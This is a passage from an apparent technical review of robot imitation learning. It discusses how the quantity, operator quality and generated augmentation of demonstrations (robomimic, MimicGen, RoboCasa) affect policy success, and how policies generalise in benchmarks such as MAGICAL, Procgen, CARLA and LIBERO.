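| Can | 76.7 | 97.3 | 100 | 79.3 | 97.3 | 100 |
| Square nut | 38.7 | 67.3 | 84.0 | 32.0 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Handing over a hammer | 6.7 | 44.0 | 71.3 | 7.3 | 33.3 | 65.3 |

Forty demonstrations are nearly enough for lifting a cube, but performance on the two hardest tasks is still improving at 200. On those two tasks, going from half of the data to all of it roughly halves the failure rate. With demonstrations from one operator, failures fall from 33% to 16% on the nut task and from 56% to 29% on the hammer task. This matches the $1/n$ rate that Foster and colleagues proved for deterministic experts, although their theorem guarantees only the slower $1/\sqrt n$ rate for people. Two tasks are too few to establish a law, but they suggest roughly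 how much another doubling might help.

Each demonstration starts with the objects in new random positions, so larger subsets contain more trajectories and more starting positions, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The objects, table and robot never change, so the gains don't show whether a policy would work on a different nut.

On the nut task, 300 demonstrations from six people gave a lower success rate than 200 from one experienced person, so the 100 extra demonstrations did not make up for the difference in who recorded the data.

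### Finding better operators

Mandlekar and colleagues grouped the six operators by experience into three pairs, labelled better, okay and worse. Each pair recorded 100 demonstrations per task, so comparisons between pairs hold the number of demonstrations fixed.

| Training data | Nut, BC | Nut, recurrent BC | Can, BC | Can, recurrent BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 worse | 22.0 | 39.3 | 56.7 | 92.0 |
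| 100 okay | 27.3 | 45.3 | 72.0 | 95.3 |
| 100 better | 58.7 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 99.3 |
| 100 better and 100 okay | 56.7 | 74.0 | 90.7 | 100 |
| 100 better and 100 worse | 46.7 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 100 |

(Belkhale and colleagues got lower scores from BC on the same groups, but in the same order.)

On the nut task, plain BC succeeds 58.7% of the time when trained on the better operators' data and 22.0% when trained on the worse operators' data. The choice of operator can therefore matter more than doubling the dataset.

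The last row shows that adding weak demonstrations to good ones hurts plain BC, which falls from 58.7% to 46.7% on the nut, but helps recurrent BC, which rises from 66.0% to 73.3%. This is a guess, but a policy with a memory may be able to tell from the last few movements which kind of operator it is following, and so avoid blending the two. But when the policies received camera images instead of exact positions, adding the worse operators' data slightly lowered recurrent BC too, from 60.0% to 57.3%.

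Good extra demonstrations help more than weak ones, even where the weak ones help. On the nut task, recurrent BC reaches about 67% success with 100 demonstrations from the single experienced operator, and 84% with another 100 from the same person. With 100 from the better pair of operators, its success rate is almost the same as with the first 100 from the single operator, but adding 100 from the worse pair raises it only to 73%.

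### The data multiple

Success rates don't tell a team how many weak demonstrations it would need to match a set of good ones. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, measured this exchange rate with robomimic's better and worse operators. They trained recurrent BC on 12 to 100 demonstrations, repeating the main comparisons on the nut task with 24 random seeds. If a share $p$ of the $N$ demonstrations comes from the worse operators, they model the success rate $q$ as

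$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=c_p+\beta\ln N .$$

The slope $\beta$ is the same for every mixture, so the curves for two datasets are parallel lines when plotted against $\ln N$. The horizontal distance between them gives the data multiple,

$$k(p)=e^{(c_0-c_p)/\beta},$$

which is how many times as many demonstrations a dataset needs to match one recorded entirely by the better operators.

Robomimic counts an attempt at the nut task as a failure if it takes more than 25 seconds. Under that limit, a dataset recorded entirely by the worse operators needs 1.55 times as many demonstrations to match a dataset of better ones, so about 62 of theirs are as useful as 40 better ones.

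Guo and colleagues ran each attempt for up to 200 seconds and recorded when it first succeeded, so they could score the same policies under different time limits. With a limit of 100 seconds, the multiple falls to 1.11, so about 44 worse demonstrations match 40 better ones. Policies trained on 100 demonstrations from the worse operators succeed 35% of the time within 25 seconds and 52% within 100. For policies trained on the better operators' demonstrations, the extra time raises success only from 55% to 57%.

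Most of the apparent difference in quality on this task was therefore a difference in speed. The worse operators took 1.93 times as long per demonstration, and 13 of their 100 demonstrations would themselves have missed the 25-second limit. Adroit's human datasets have the same problem. When Guo and colleagues removed the steps in which the gripper hardly moved, the 1.93 ratio fell only to 1.81, so the worse operators were slow mostly because they moved slowly throughout, not because they paused to think.

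On the can task, by contrast, the multiple falls only from 1.88 at a 25-second limit to 1.61 at 100 seconds, so most of the gap there has some cause other than slowness. Slowness also reduces throughput even when a policy eventually succeeds. On the nut task with a 100-second limit, policies trained on the worse operators' data succeed 26% fewer times per unit of running time.

The multiple of 1.55 is an average over the dataset sizes tested. The lines for datasets with worse demonstrations are slightly flatter than the line for better ones, which suggests that the multiple grows by about 31% between 12 and 100 demonstrations, though the margin of error is wide. The 1.55 figure may not hold for thousands of demonstrations.

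### Why a mixture is worth less than its parts

Teams often pool whatever their operators record. Guo and colleagues found that it took about 55 demonstrations from an even mixture of better and worse ones to match 40 better ones. That is 13% more than the roughly 49 expected if each demonstration were worth as much in the mixture as in a dataset from its own group. Under that assumption, a better demonstration counts as 1 and a worse one as $1/1.55=0.65$, so the average is 0.82.

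With a 100-second limit, the mixture is predicted to need about 42 demonstrations but actually needs about 48, more than the 44 that would be enough from the worse operators alone. Guo and colleagues also saw this in the success rates. With 100 demonstrations, the policy trained on an even mixture of better and worse operators' data succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for the policy trained only on the worse operators' data.

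Long demonstrations dominate training, but this isn't the cause of the extra requirement. Robomimic's software draws training examples uniformly from all recorded steps, so the slower operators supply 66% of the examples in an even mixture. When Guo and colleagues retrained the policies with a method that draws every demonstration equally often, the extra requirement was 14%, compared with 15% under the usual method in the same experiment. Late finishes aren't the cause either, because the figure stays between 13% and 14% at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds.

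The remaining explanation is that the demonstrations conflict in some way. Guo and colleagues point to differences in pace. If two people move at different speeds, the same arm position is paired with a large movement in one recording and a small one in another, so the position alone doesn't determine which movement to copy. Memory should help, but the policies in these experiments cleared their memory every half second, so they may have repeatedly lost information about the pace.

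The conflict may come more from combining people than from combining good and bad operators. Guo and colleagues' policy did better when trained on 40 demonstrations from just one of the two better operators than on 40 from both. The difference was 0.60 in log-odds, which would raise a success rate of 40% to about 55%. This supports Belkhale and colleagues' case for consistent actions and adds human data, where their own evidence was weak. But the comparison comes from two people on one task, and the extra requirement on the can task was smaller, at 9%.

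### What weaker demonstrations should cost

On the nut task, it takes 1.55 demonstrations from worse operators to replace one from a better operator, and each takes 1.93 times as long to record, so the worse operators need about three times as many hours. If recording time is the only cost, hiring them saves money only if they earn less than a third of the better operators' hourly wage, for example under $10 if the better operators earn $30.

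The break-even wage is lower for a team that is adding to good data. Adding 40 worse demonstrations to 40 better ones improves the policy as much as adding 18.4 better ones would, so it takes 2.2 worse demonstrations to match one better one. Without the penalty for mixing, the 40 worse demonstrations would match about 26 better ones. The break-even wage falls to 24% of the experienced operator's, or about $7 an hour. A limit of 100 seconds raises the earlier break-even wage to 47% and this one to 35%.

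Weak demonstrations that already exist can be added without any more recording. Guo and colleagues tested four such additions, from 12 demonstrations added to 12 up to 40 added to 40, and success rose in all four. This may depend on the learning algorithm, as robomimic's results with plain BC show.

In these experiments, people from both groups demonstrated the same task over the same range of starting positions, so the data multiple isolates the effect of the data's source fairly well. By contrast, adding demonstrations to an existing set changes the number of demonstrations, their coverage and the mix of people at the same time.

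### How MimicGen multiplies demonstrations

Much of what a person demonstrates is repetitive. The movement that grasps a mug is nearly the same wherever the mug stands on the table, so a program could shift one recorded grasp to many positions. Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *MimicGen*, built a system that does this. It needs to know which object each part of the task involves, and where that object is when the part begins. On the nut task, it works as follows:

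1. It cuts each human demonstration into segments that each concern a single object. Here, one segment grasps the nut and the other places it on the peg.
2. It creates a new scene with the objects in new positions.
3. It picks a recorded segment for grasping the nut, either at random or from the demonstrations in which the nut's position was most similar.
4. It moves and rotates the recorded path of the gripper so that the path has the same relation to the nut as before.
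5. It adds a short straight movement from the gripper's current position to the start of the new path.
6. The robot follows the path, opening and closing the gripper as the person did, with a little random noise added to its actions.
7. It repeats steps 3 to 6 for the peg, and keeps the result only if the nut ends up in place.

Step 4 is a single formula. Write $O$ for the object's original position and orientation, $O'$ for the new ones, and $C_t$ for the gripper's recorded target at step $t$, all as $4\times4$ matrices. The new target is

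$$C'_t = O'\,O^{-1}\,C_t .$$

The product $O^{-1}C_t$ gives the gripper's target relative to the object, and multiplying by $O'$ places that target in the new scene. If the gripper was 5 cm east of a mug, and in the new scene the mug has moved and turned 90° anticlockwise, the gripper goes 5 cm north of the mug's new position.

Software adds the scenes, connecting movements and noise to segments recorded from a person. From 10 human demonstrations of each task, the system produced 1,000 successful new ones. Policies trained on the generated data did far better than those trained on the original 10. With camera images as input, the success rate rose from 11% to 91% on the nut task and from 1% to 82% on a three-part assembly task.

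### More copies or more scenes

That comparison changes both the number of demonstrations and their coverage. Mandlekar and colleagues ran two tests that help separate the effects of the two. In one, the robot replayed the 10 human demonstrations in their original scenes with added noise, until 1,000 replays had succeeded. In the other, MimicGen adapted the demonstrations to 1,000 new scenes without adding noise. The table shows success rates in per cent on the nut task and on Threading, in which the robot inserts a needle into a hole on a tripod.

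| Training data | Nut, images | Threading, images | Nut, exact positions | Threading, exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 human demonstrations | 11.3 | 19.3 | 18.7 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 noisy replays, same scenes | 42.0 | 74.0 | 60.7 | 34.7 |
| 1,000 in new scenes, no noise | 72.0 | 59.3 | 82.0 | 69.3 |
| 1,000 in new scenes, with noise | 90.7 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.3 |

The noisy replays and the full MimicGen data have the same number of demonstrations and the same amount of noise, but the full MimicGen data covers more scenes. That difference alone raises success by 24 to 63 points, which is some of the clearest evidence in this literature that covering new scenes helps more than adding demonstrations of the same ones.

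Removing the noise also lowers performance by 16 to 39 points. The noise adds small corrections around the path, while the new scenes add object positions. Policies need both, and no row with only one of them comes close to the last row. Which matters more seems to depend on the task and the input. On Threading, the noisy replays beat the noiseless new scenes when the policy used images but did much worse when it used exact positions, and there is no obvious reason for the reversal.

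### Generated against human demonstrations

Recording 10 demonstrations and generating 200 from them takes a person far less time than recording all 200. Mandlekar and colleagues compared the two kinds of dataset on several tasks and found that the resulting policies performed similarly in most cases. Both datasets had the same number of demonstrations and the same range of scenes, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the data's source.

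The result doesn't show that the adapted movements are as good as fresh human ones, because the generated data include deliberate noise and ordinary human recordings don't. That noise improves policies considerably. A fairer test would add noise to the human demonstrations during recording, as DART does. But for a team choosing between the two methods as they stand, the result strongly favours the generator.

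Starting with more human demonstrations helped little. Going from 10 to 50 or 200 changed success by between 2 and 21 points on two tasks. A single demonstration was enough for the assembly task but gave much worse results on the nut task. The human demonstrations also didn't need to cover a wide range of positions, because the software supplied that coverage. When the operator recorded 10 demonstrations across a much wider range, policies trained on the generated data did about as well on the nut task and somewhat worse on the assembly task.

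The operator's skill also mattered less. MimicGen generated data from 10 demonstrations by one of robomimic's worse operators, and a policy trained on that data reached 91% on the nut task, the same as with an experienced operator. When the test used a wider range of positions, the results for the two operators differed by 14 points with images and 4 points with exact positions. Belkhale and colleagues likewise found that imperfect actions do less harm when data is plentiful. Each generated dataset also came from one person's demonstrations, which avoided the problem of mixing operators.

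The gains from extra demonstrations eventually level off. Increasing the number of generated demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 gave a large improvement, but increasing it from 1,000 to 5,000 gave little. Some of these tasks were already close to 100%, so they could improve little. On the others, adapting the same 10 demonstrations may eventually stop producing anything new. In OCBench, more data from an unchanged script made two policies slightly worse.

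### Gaps and artefacts in generated data

Because MimicGen keeps only successful attempts, its data can contain few examples of situations where adaptation tends to fail. On a gear assembly task, only 8% of attempts succeeded, and more than 850 of the 1,000 demonstrations came from three of the 10 human ones.

To look for gaps, Mandlekar and colleagues divided the possible object positions into bins and counted how many contained at least one demonstration. The share was 99% for a coffee-making task, 71% for Threading and 44% for the three-part assembly. Chance explains most of the shortfall for Threading, although they read the low figures as signs of bias. Threading's positions fall into 729 bins, and 1,000 demonstrations scattered at random would reach only about 75% of them.

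Generated data worked far less well on a real robot than in simulation. A policy trained on 200 generated demonstrations stacked cubes 36% of the time, and one trained on 100 made coffee 14% of the time. Policies trained on the 10 original demonstrations never succeeded, even in a narrower area. One likely reason for the gap with simulation is the smaller datasets. Another is the connecting movement, which had to be slow for safety and took 25 steps, after which the robot held still for 25 more. Using the same settings in simulation lowered success on a stacking task from 99% to 69%.

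Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that these stretches are hard to imitate because they have little to do with what the cameras show. Holding still causes the same trouble as a human demonstrator's pauses. A different learner, a diffusion policy, did much better on the same stacking data, succeeding 76% of the time.

### Fifty human demonstrations or thousands of generated ones

In the MimicGen tests, each task had its own policy. *RoboCasa* (Nasiriany, Maddukuri and colleagues, 2024) used the same generator for a harder problem, training one policy on 24 kitchen tasks in a simulator with 120 kitchens. Four people recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, every one in a randomly chosen kitchen, and MimicGen turned each set of 50 into 3,000. The policy was tested on objects it had never seen, in five kitchens, two of which had a new style. The table gives success rates in per cent, with averages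 for two groups of tasks calculated from the individual results.

| | 50 human | 100 generated | 300 generated | 3,000 generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 tasks | 28.8 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 47.6 |
| Picking and placing (8 tasks) | 3.8 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 24.0 |
| Opening and closing doors (4 tasks) | 39.5 | 38.5 | 53.5 | 59.5 |

Twice as many generated demonstrations did 2.5 points worse than the human ones, a difference that could be chance. If success rises steadily with the logarithm of the dataset's size, about 140 generated demonstrations would match 50 human ones. That is a data multiple of roughly 2.7, in Guo and colleagues' terms.

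This result is less favourable to the generator than MimicGen's own comparison at equal numbers. That may be because the fifty human recordings, made in random kitchens, already vary a great deal. In each one, a person chose how to grasp a particular object, whereas generated demonstrations reuse old grasps. Nasiriany and colleagues also report that many generated trajectories were jerky or included collisions, even though they counted as successes.

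The generated data gives better results because it is easy to produce in bulk. With 3,000 demonstrations per task, success was 19 points higher than with the human data alone, and still rising. RoboCasa has no equivalent of the noisy replays, so it can't show directly how much of this gain comes from new scenes. Going from 300 to 3,000 demonstrations added 6 points on the door tasks, which involve only six different doors, and 15 points on the pick-and-place tasks, which involve dozens of kinds of object. The larger gain on the more varied tasks hints that new scenes matter, though the door tasks were also easier and already had higher success rates.

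Training first on the generated data also helped policies learn other tasks. On five longer activities, such as putting vegetables on a cutting board, policies trained only on 50 human demonstrations succeeded 0.4% of the time on average, compared with 4.8% for policies that had first trained on the generated data for simple tasks. In a real kitchen, adding all the simulated data to 50 real demonstrations per task raised success from 13.6% to 24.4% with familiar objects. These are large relative gains, but the policies still failed most of the time.

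### Starting from a single demonstration

Later generators need even fewer human demonstrations. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DemoHLM*, extended MimicGen's approach to a humanoid robot that has to walk to an object before handling it. A person wearing a headset demonstrates each task once in simulation. For every new starting position, a controller walks the robot to the right spot, and the system then adapts the recorded arm movements to the object's new position. After contact, the system sets the hands' targets relative to where the hands were when they touched the object, because an object such as a lifted box moves with them.

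The table shows how success, in per cent, changed with the number of generated demonstrations.

| | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a box | 86.4 | 94.1 | 96.2 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| Pushing a cube | 52.4 | 63.1 | 68.5 | 73.2 | 89.3 |
| Opening a cabinet | 18.9 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 54.9 | 67.3 |
| Average of ten tasks | 42.5 | 54.4 | 62.4 | 67.8 | 76.5 |

Performance on lifting a box levels off at 1,000 demonstrations because there is almost nothing left to gain. Performance on pushing a cube improves by another 16 points between 1,000 and 5,000. On average, the first doubling adds 12 points, and each doubling beyond 1,000 adds about 4. The dataset size at which generated data stops helping depends on how hard the task is and how widely the starting positions vary.

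All 5,000 demonstrations of a task come from one human performance, so they add new positions for the robot and the object but no new objects or ways of doing the task. The learner also limits how much the data helps. On passing a cube from one gripper to the other, a simple network reached only 15% with the 5,000 demonstrations, while two more elaborate policies reached about 53%.

*Scaling Single Human Demonstrations for Imitation Learning using Generative Foundational Models* (Heppert, Nguyen and Valada, 2026) adds new object shapes as well as new positions. Its system, Real2Gen, starts from a video with depth information of a person doing the task once by hand. It extracts the path of the object the person moves. A generative model then turns the object's image into several different 3D models, which the system scales to a realistic size. In simulation, a script grasps one of these models,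 moves it as the person did or places it on the target, and records the attempt if it succeeds.

Heppert and colleagues produced 800 demonstrations with five generated shapes for each of three tasks, such as putting a sponge on a tray. They tested the trained policies on 3D models from a separate collection. The policies succeeded 37.5% of the time on average, compared with 10.9% for DITTO, an earlier method that transfers the object's path from a demonstration video to the new scene without training a policy. DITTO differs in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the amount of data.

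Real2Gen's data comes only partly from a person, who contributes one path for one object. A script selects the grasp, and a motion planner generates every movement of the arm. Such a dataset should contain few of the pauses and changes of pace that make people hard to imitate, but any skill in gripping or inserting that the script lacks will be missing from the data too.

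## Tests in situations the demonstrations did not cover

Most of the experiments so far tested a policy in the environment its demonstrations came from, with objects in new positions from the same range. Such tests can be very easy to pass. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, recorded one attempt at MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They then replayed the same actions in 100 new episodes, ignoring the state. The replays averaged −104.9, slightly better than the original attempt's −106.5 and above the −110 at which the task counts as solved. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they copied the expert's action from the recorded state closest to the current one. This gave a return of 3,530, compared with 3,536 for the expert.

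A policy that has only memorised its demonstrations can therefore do well on these tasks. Harder tests change something that the demonstrations kept fixed, such as the layout, level, physics or camera.

### Ten demonstrations of a single scene

MAGICAL, a block-pushing benchmark by Toyer and colleagues, has eight tasks, such as arranging blocks in a line or pushing every block of one colour into a region. The researchers recorded 25 demonstrations of each task themselves, using a keyboard, and each training run used 10 of them. An attempt lasts 40 to 320 steps, depending on the task, so ten demonstrations contain at most 3,200 transitions.

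They trained policies with BC and with GAIL, Ho and Ermon's adversarial method, five times per task. Each policy made 100 attempts at each test variant. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is the score for doing nothing. Each figure is an average over the tasks to which the variant applies. The figures for friction and the number of blocks come from the individual task results.

| Test | BC | GAIL |
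|---|---|---|
| Same scene as the demonstrations | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Slightly changed friction and motor strength | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Positions shifted by up to 5% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| New block shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| New colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Completely new layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| New number of blocks, also with new positions, colours and shapes | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The policies depended heavily on where things were. In one task, the robot had to find the block whose colour didn't match its region and push it out, but the trained policy drove the robot in the same forward arc wherever it started. New colours also caused failures, even in tasks where colour was irrelevant. When a block had an unfamiliar colour, some policies froze and others drove the wrong way.

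MAGICAL keeps the amount and source of the data fixed, so these scores show only the effect of missing coverage. In one experiment that did add data, Toyer and colleagues trained a single network on all eight tasks, giving it 80 demonstrations instead of 10. BC's score on new layouts stayed at 0.14, and its score on new colours fell to 0.30. They suspect the network used colour to tell the tasks apart. Each task's demonstrations still came from one fixed scene, so the extra 70 added no new layouts for any task.

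### What altered images can teach

Toyer and colleagues also used augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the recorded images while keeping the recorded actions. They shifted each image by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, changed its colours a little and added noise to the pixels. For BC, the effect depended on the test:

| Test | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
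|---|---|---|
| Same scene | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Positions shifted by up to 5% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| New block shapes | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| New colours | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Completely new layout | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the shifts and rotations. When the researchers removed only those two, the score on new colours fell back to 0.33, so changing the colours of the training images evidently did little, even on new colours. The hues changed by at most about 9 degrees on the colour wheel, which leaves a red block looking red. Larger changes might have helped more.

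Augmentation fails on new layouts because it keeps the recorded action. Pairing an image shifted by a few pixels with the original action trains the policy to do the same thing when the picture changes slightly. In a new layout, the robot may have to turn left where every demonstrator turned right, and none of the altered images is paired with a left turn. Larger shifts would not help, because the recorded action would be wrong for the altered image.

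Changing the camera had a much larger effect on one task, in which the robot drives into a goal region. By default, the view in MAGICAL moves and turns with the robot. GAIL scored 0.71 on new layouts with this view and 0.08 with a fixed view of the whole workspace. With the robot-centred view, policies learned to turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive forward, a strategy that works in most layouts. On new colours, however, GAIL did worse with the robot-centred view, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.95 for the fixed one.

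### More levels or more transitions

MAGICAL can't show whether more demonstrations, or demonstrations of more scenes, would have helped. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with program-generated levels. They trained an RL expert for each game and recorded a million transitions on 200 levels. They trained policies on these recordings and tested them on 100 other levels.

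BC did better than three offline RL methods on both the training levels and the new ones. It also beat two transformer policies, which receive the earlier part of the episode as well as the current state. One of these, BC with a transformer, was close to ordinary BC on the training levels but well behind on new ones, so memory seems to have hurt generalisation here. Every method trained on recordings did worse than online RL, in which the policy plays the game during training.

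BC still did better than offline RL when half of the data came from a weaker version of the expert that earned half the expert's score. Kumar and colleagues argue that offline RL should do better on noisy data with rewards, but their theory assumes a single environment. When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on one level, offline RL did match or beat BC on mixed data in most games. With 200 levels, the offline RL methods did worse than BC even on the levels in their data, so part of their difficulty was fitting many levels at once.

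Two experiments then compared the effects of size and variety:

- The researchers kept the 200 levels and increased the expert data from 1 million transitions to 5 million and then 10 million. Scores rose slightly on both training levels and new levels, and the gap between them stayed about the same.
- They kept the million transitions and increased the number of levels from 200 in steps up to 100,000. Scores on the training levels barely changed, but scores on new levels rose substantially for all the methods.

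In the first experiment, increasing the average number of transitions per level from 5,000 to 50,000 brought little benefit. The result of the second experiment is consistent with the PAC-Bayes guarantee, which tightens as the number of training environments increases.

However, the second experiment changed the expert as well as the levels, because Mediratta and colleagues trained a new expert for each number of levels, on those levels. An expert that has practised on 100,000 levels probably plays in a more general way than one that has practised on 200, and policies trained to imitate it may do the same. The largest setting also adds fewer levels to the data than the tenfold increase in available levels suggests. If an episode lasts 100 steps, a million transitions hold 10,000 episodes. With levels drawn at random, these episodes would cover about 6,300 different levels out of 10,000, or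 about 9,500 out of 100,000, which is only about 50% more. Training one expert on 100,000 levels and recording it on either 200 or 10,000 of them would separate the effect of the expert from the effect of the number of levels in the data.

MimicGen's comparison of noisy replays with new scenes avoids this problem because all its data came from the same 10 human demonstrations, and the more varied data also gave better results. New levels therefore probably help more than extra transitions, although the effect may be smaller than the Procgen experiment suggests.

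### Human shoppers and a cloned one

Mediratta and colleagues also used WebShop, a simulated online shop with more than a million real products. The agent receives a written request and has to search, choose options and buy a suitable item. The human data consist of 452 trajectories, with 398 instructions for training and 54 for validation. The test uses 500 other instructions.

BC again scored higher than the offline RL methods on both training and new instructions, and its two scores were fairly close. With longer training, all the methods did much better on the training instructions and worse on the new ones. With so few human trajectories, the length of training can affect generalisation considerably.

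The larger datasets contained between 100 and 10,000 episodes recorded from a policy that had itself learned by behavioural cloning. Performance rose sharply once the data contained about 500 episodes, and changed little after that. Extra episodes brought new instructions, so the amount and coverage of the data grew together. The plateau may reflect the demonstrator's limits, since a policy trained on more episodes from an imperfect shopping policy still mostly learns to copy that policy.

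### The brake light

More data can also fail to help when the recordings contain a misleading cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. If the learner's camera shows the dashboard, a policy can match the recordings closely by braking whenever the light is on. But when that policy drives, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so it may never start to brake for a pedestrian.

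Suppose a driver stops for a pedestrian and brakes for 50 frames, and a dashboard light comes on one frame after the driver presses the pedal. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on matches the driver in 49 of those frames but misses the first, when the driver reacted to the pedestrian. A policy that cannot see the dashboard has to respond to the pedestrian, and it drives better even though it has less information.

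De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input. Policies with this extra input generally earned lower rewards, even though they predicted the expert's actions well on held-out data. The policy's own actions cause the distribution shift, so it can occur without any new level or object. Policies trained on human data are probably especially prone to this problem, because people move smoothly and pause, which makes their last action a good predictor of the next.

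More recordings of the same driver would add more frames in which the pedestrian is visible and the light is off, but those frames would still be 2% of the braking frames. With unlimited data and a good enough network, the policy could learn what to do in them. Finding out which cue matters takes less data. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of the inputs, then chose among the subsets by running the policy or by asking the expert about selected states. As with DAgger, a small amount of the right interaction can replace many recordings.

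### A hundred hours of driving

For *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) recorded up to 100 hours of a scripted driver in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained policies to imitate it and tested them in a town and in weather that the recordings did not include. Training on more hours of driving did not reliably improve the policies, and in some conditions made them worse.

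They attribute this to the extra hours being mostly uneventful driving. More data from the same source mainly adds lane-following, and the variety of reactions to other cars and pedestrians grows much more slowly than the dataset.

The clearest example from Codevilla and colleagues is a car that stops and doesn't start again. Nearly every recorded frame of a car waiting at a red light shows zero speed and no acceleration. The policy therefore learns that a stopped car should stay stopped, although the driver was responding to the light. The researchers reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to use what the camera showed.

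The trend warrants some caution because policies trained on identical data also differed considerably depending on their random starting weights. But Park and Levine later found small reversals on two of their tasks while holding the data distribution fixed, so biased data is not the only possible cause.

### Changed gravity and mass

The demonstrations in these driving and game tests came from the same physics as the tests. Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, changed the gravity or the body mass of four simulated robots. They trained one RL expert at 50% of the normal value and another at 150%, and recorded 50 trajectories of 1,000 steps from each. Their adversarial imitation method, RIME, has the learner practise in both settings and uses a set of discriminators to compare it with both experts. They tested it at 5%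 intervals from 50% to 150%, so nearly all the tests used physics that neither expert had trained in.

They then reduced the number of trajectories. Each cell lists the average return over the range, followed by the lowest return.

| Trajectories per expert | Hopper, gravity | Walker2d, gravity | HalfCheetah, mass | Ant, gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,887 / 2,332 | 4,577 / 4,261 | 3,959 / 3,157 | 4,402 / 3,910 |
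| 25 | 2,775 / 2,021 | 4,456 / 4,044 | 4,185 / 3,320 | 4,446 / 3,667 |
| 10 | 2,571 / 1,812 | 4,243 / 3,530 | 4,025 / 3,222 | 4,555 / 4,039 |
| 5 | 2,323 / 1,754 | 4,514 / 3,906 | 3,699 / 2,718 | 4,563 / 3,986 |

With changed gravity, using a tenth of the data lowered the average return by 20% on Hopper and about 1% on Walker2d, and raised it slightly on Ant. Hopper with changed gravity was the only one of the eight combinations of robot and change in which the average return fell by more than 7%. Chae and colleagues note that performance there is unusually sensitive to the physics. A single outlier is weak evidence, but a plausible reading is that extra trajectories help most where small changes in gravity call for quite different movements.

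The learning method mattered more than the number of trajectories. In tests with changed gravity, BC trained on all 50 trajectories per expert averaged 1,130 on Hopper and 971 on Walker2d, while RIME trained on five averaged 2,323 and 4,514. However, RIME's learner also practised for 10 million steps in the simulator.

When Chae and colleagues added a third expert at normal gravity, BC had 50% more data, covering the range of gravity more densely, but its average return fell on three of the four robots, including from 1,130 to 799 on Hopper. The state doesn't include the strength of gravity, so the three experts probably gave BC conflicting actions for similar states. A learner that received demonstrations from all three settings but practised only at normal gravity still did poorly when gravity changed.

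These results isolate the effect of the number of trajectories well, because the experts and their settings stayed the same. They apply to changes between two extremes that the demonstrations included, and to demonstrators trained by RL.

### New mazes

Gavenski and Rodrigues built a test, Labyrinth, to guarantee that the training and test environments differed. They generated 300 different mazes of five by five squares and used 100 each for training, validation and testing. A solver supplied shortest paths as demonstrations. The start was always at the lower left and the goal at the upper right, so only the walls changed.

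BC solved 37% of the training mazes and 2% of the test mazes. GAIL solved 61% and 3%. DAgger, which had access to the correct move in any state it reached in the training mazes, solved 57% and 4%. None of the six methods solved more than 5% of the test mazes.

But BC had not learned its own training mazes, so much of this failure was underfitting. With ten times as many passes through the same data, BC solved all the training mazes and 34% of the new ones. With a larger network, it solved 53% of the new ones. As with Park and Levine's rescaled inputs, the choice of learner strongly affected performance with the same demonstrations.

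Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that even the better policies had not learned to navigate. That seems a little harsh for a policy that solves half the mazes it has never seen. The remaining failures could also mean that 100 mazes are too few. The Procgen results make this plausible, but Gavenski and Rodrigues did not vary the number of mazes in their main experiments.

### Moved objects, cameras and arms

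Developers train larger models, known as vision-language-action models, on a wide range of robot data before fine-tuning them on a particular task, so these models might cope better. The usual test for them is LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with human demonstrations, on which many score above 90%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible changes in the objects' starting positions.

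When the researchers moved the objects more than 0.2 units in the simulator, OpenVLA and π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, failed completely. The newer π0.5 kept working up to about 0.4 units. When they removed the target object, the robot still reached for the place where it usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot carried out the original task.

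*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of them. The last row shows a later model from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026). OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA fine-tuned with a different method.

| | Original | Camera | Arm's start | Instruction | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
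| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Local action frame (2026) | – | 69.7 | 66.0 | 80.1 | 98.3 | 93.3 | 84.0 | 82.1 |

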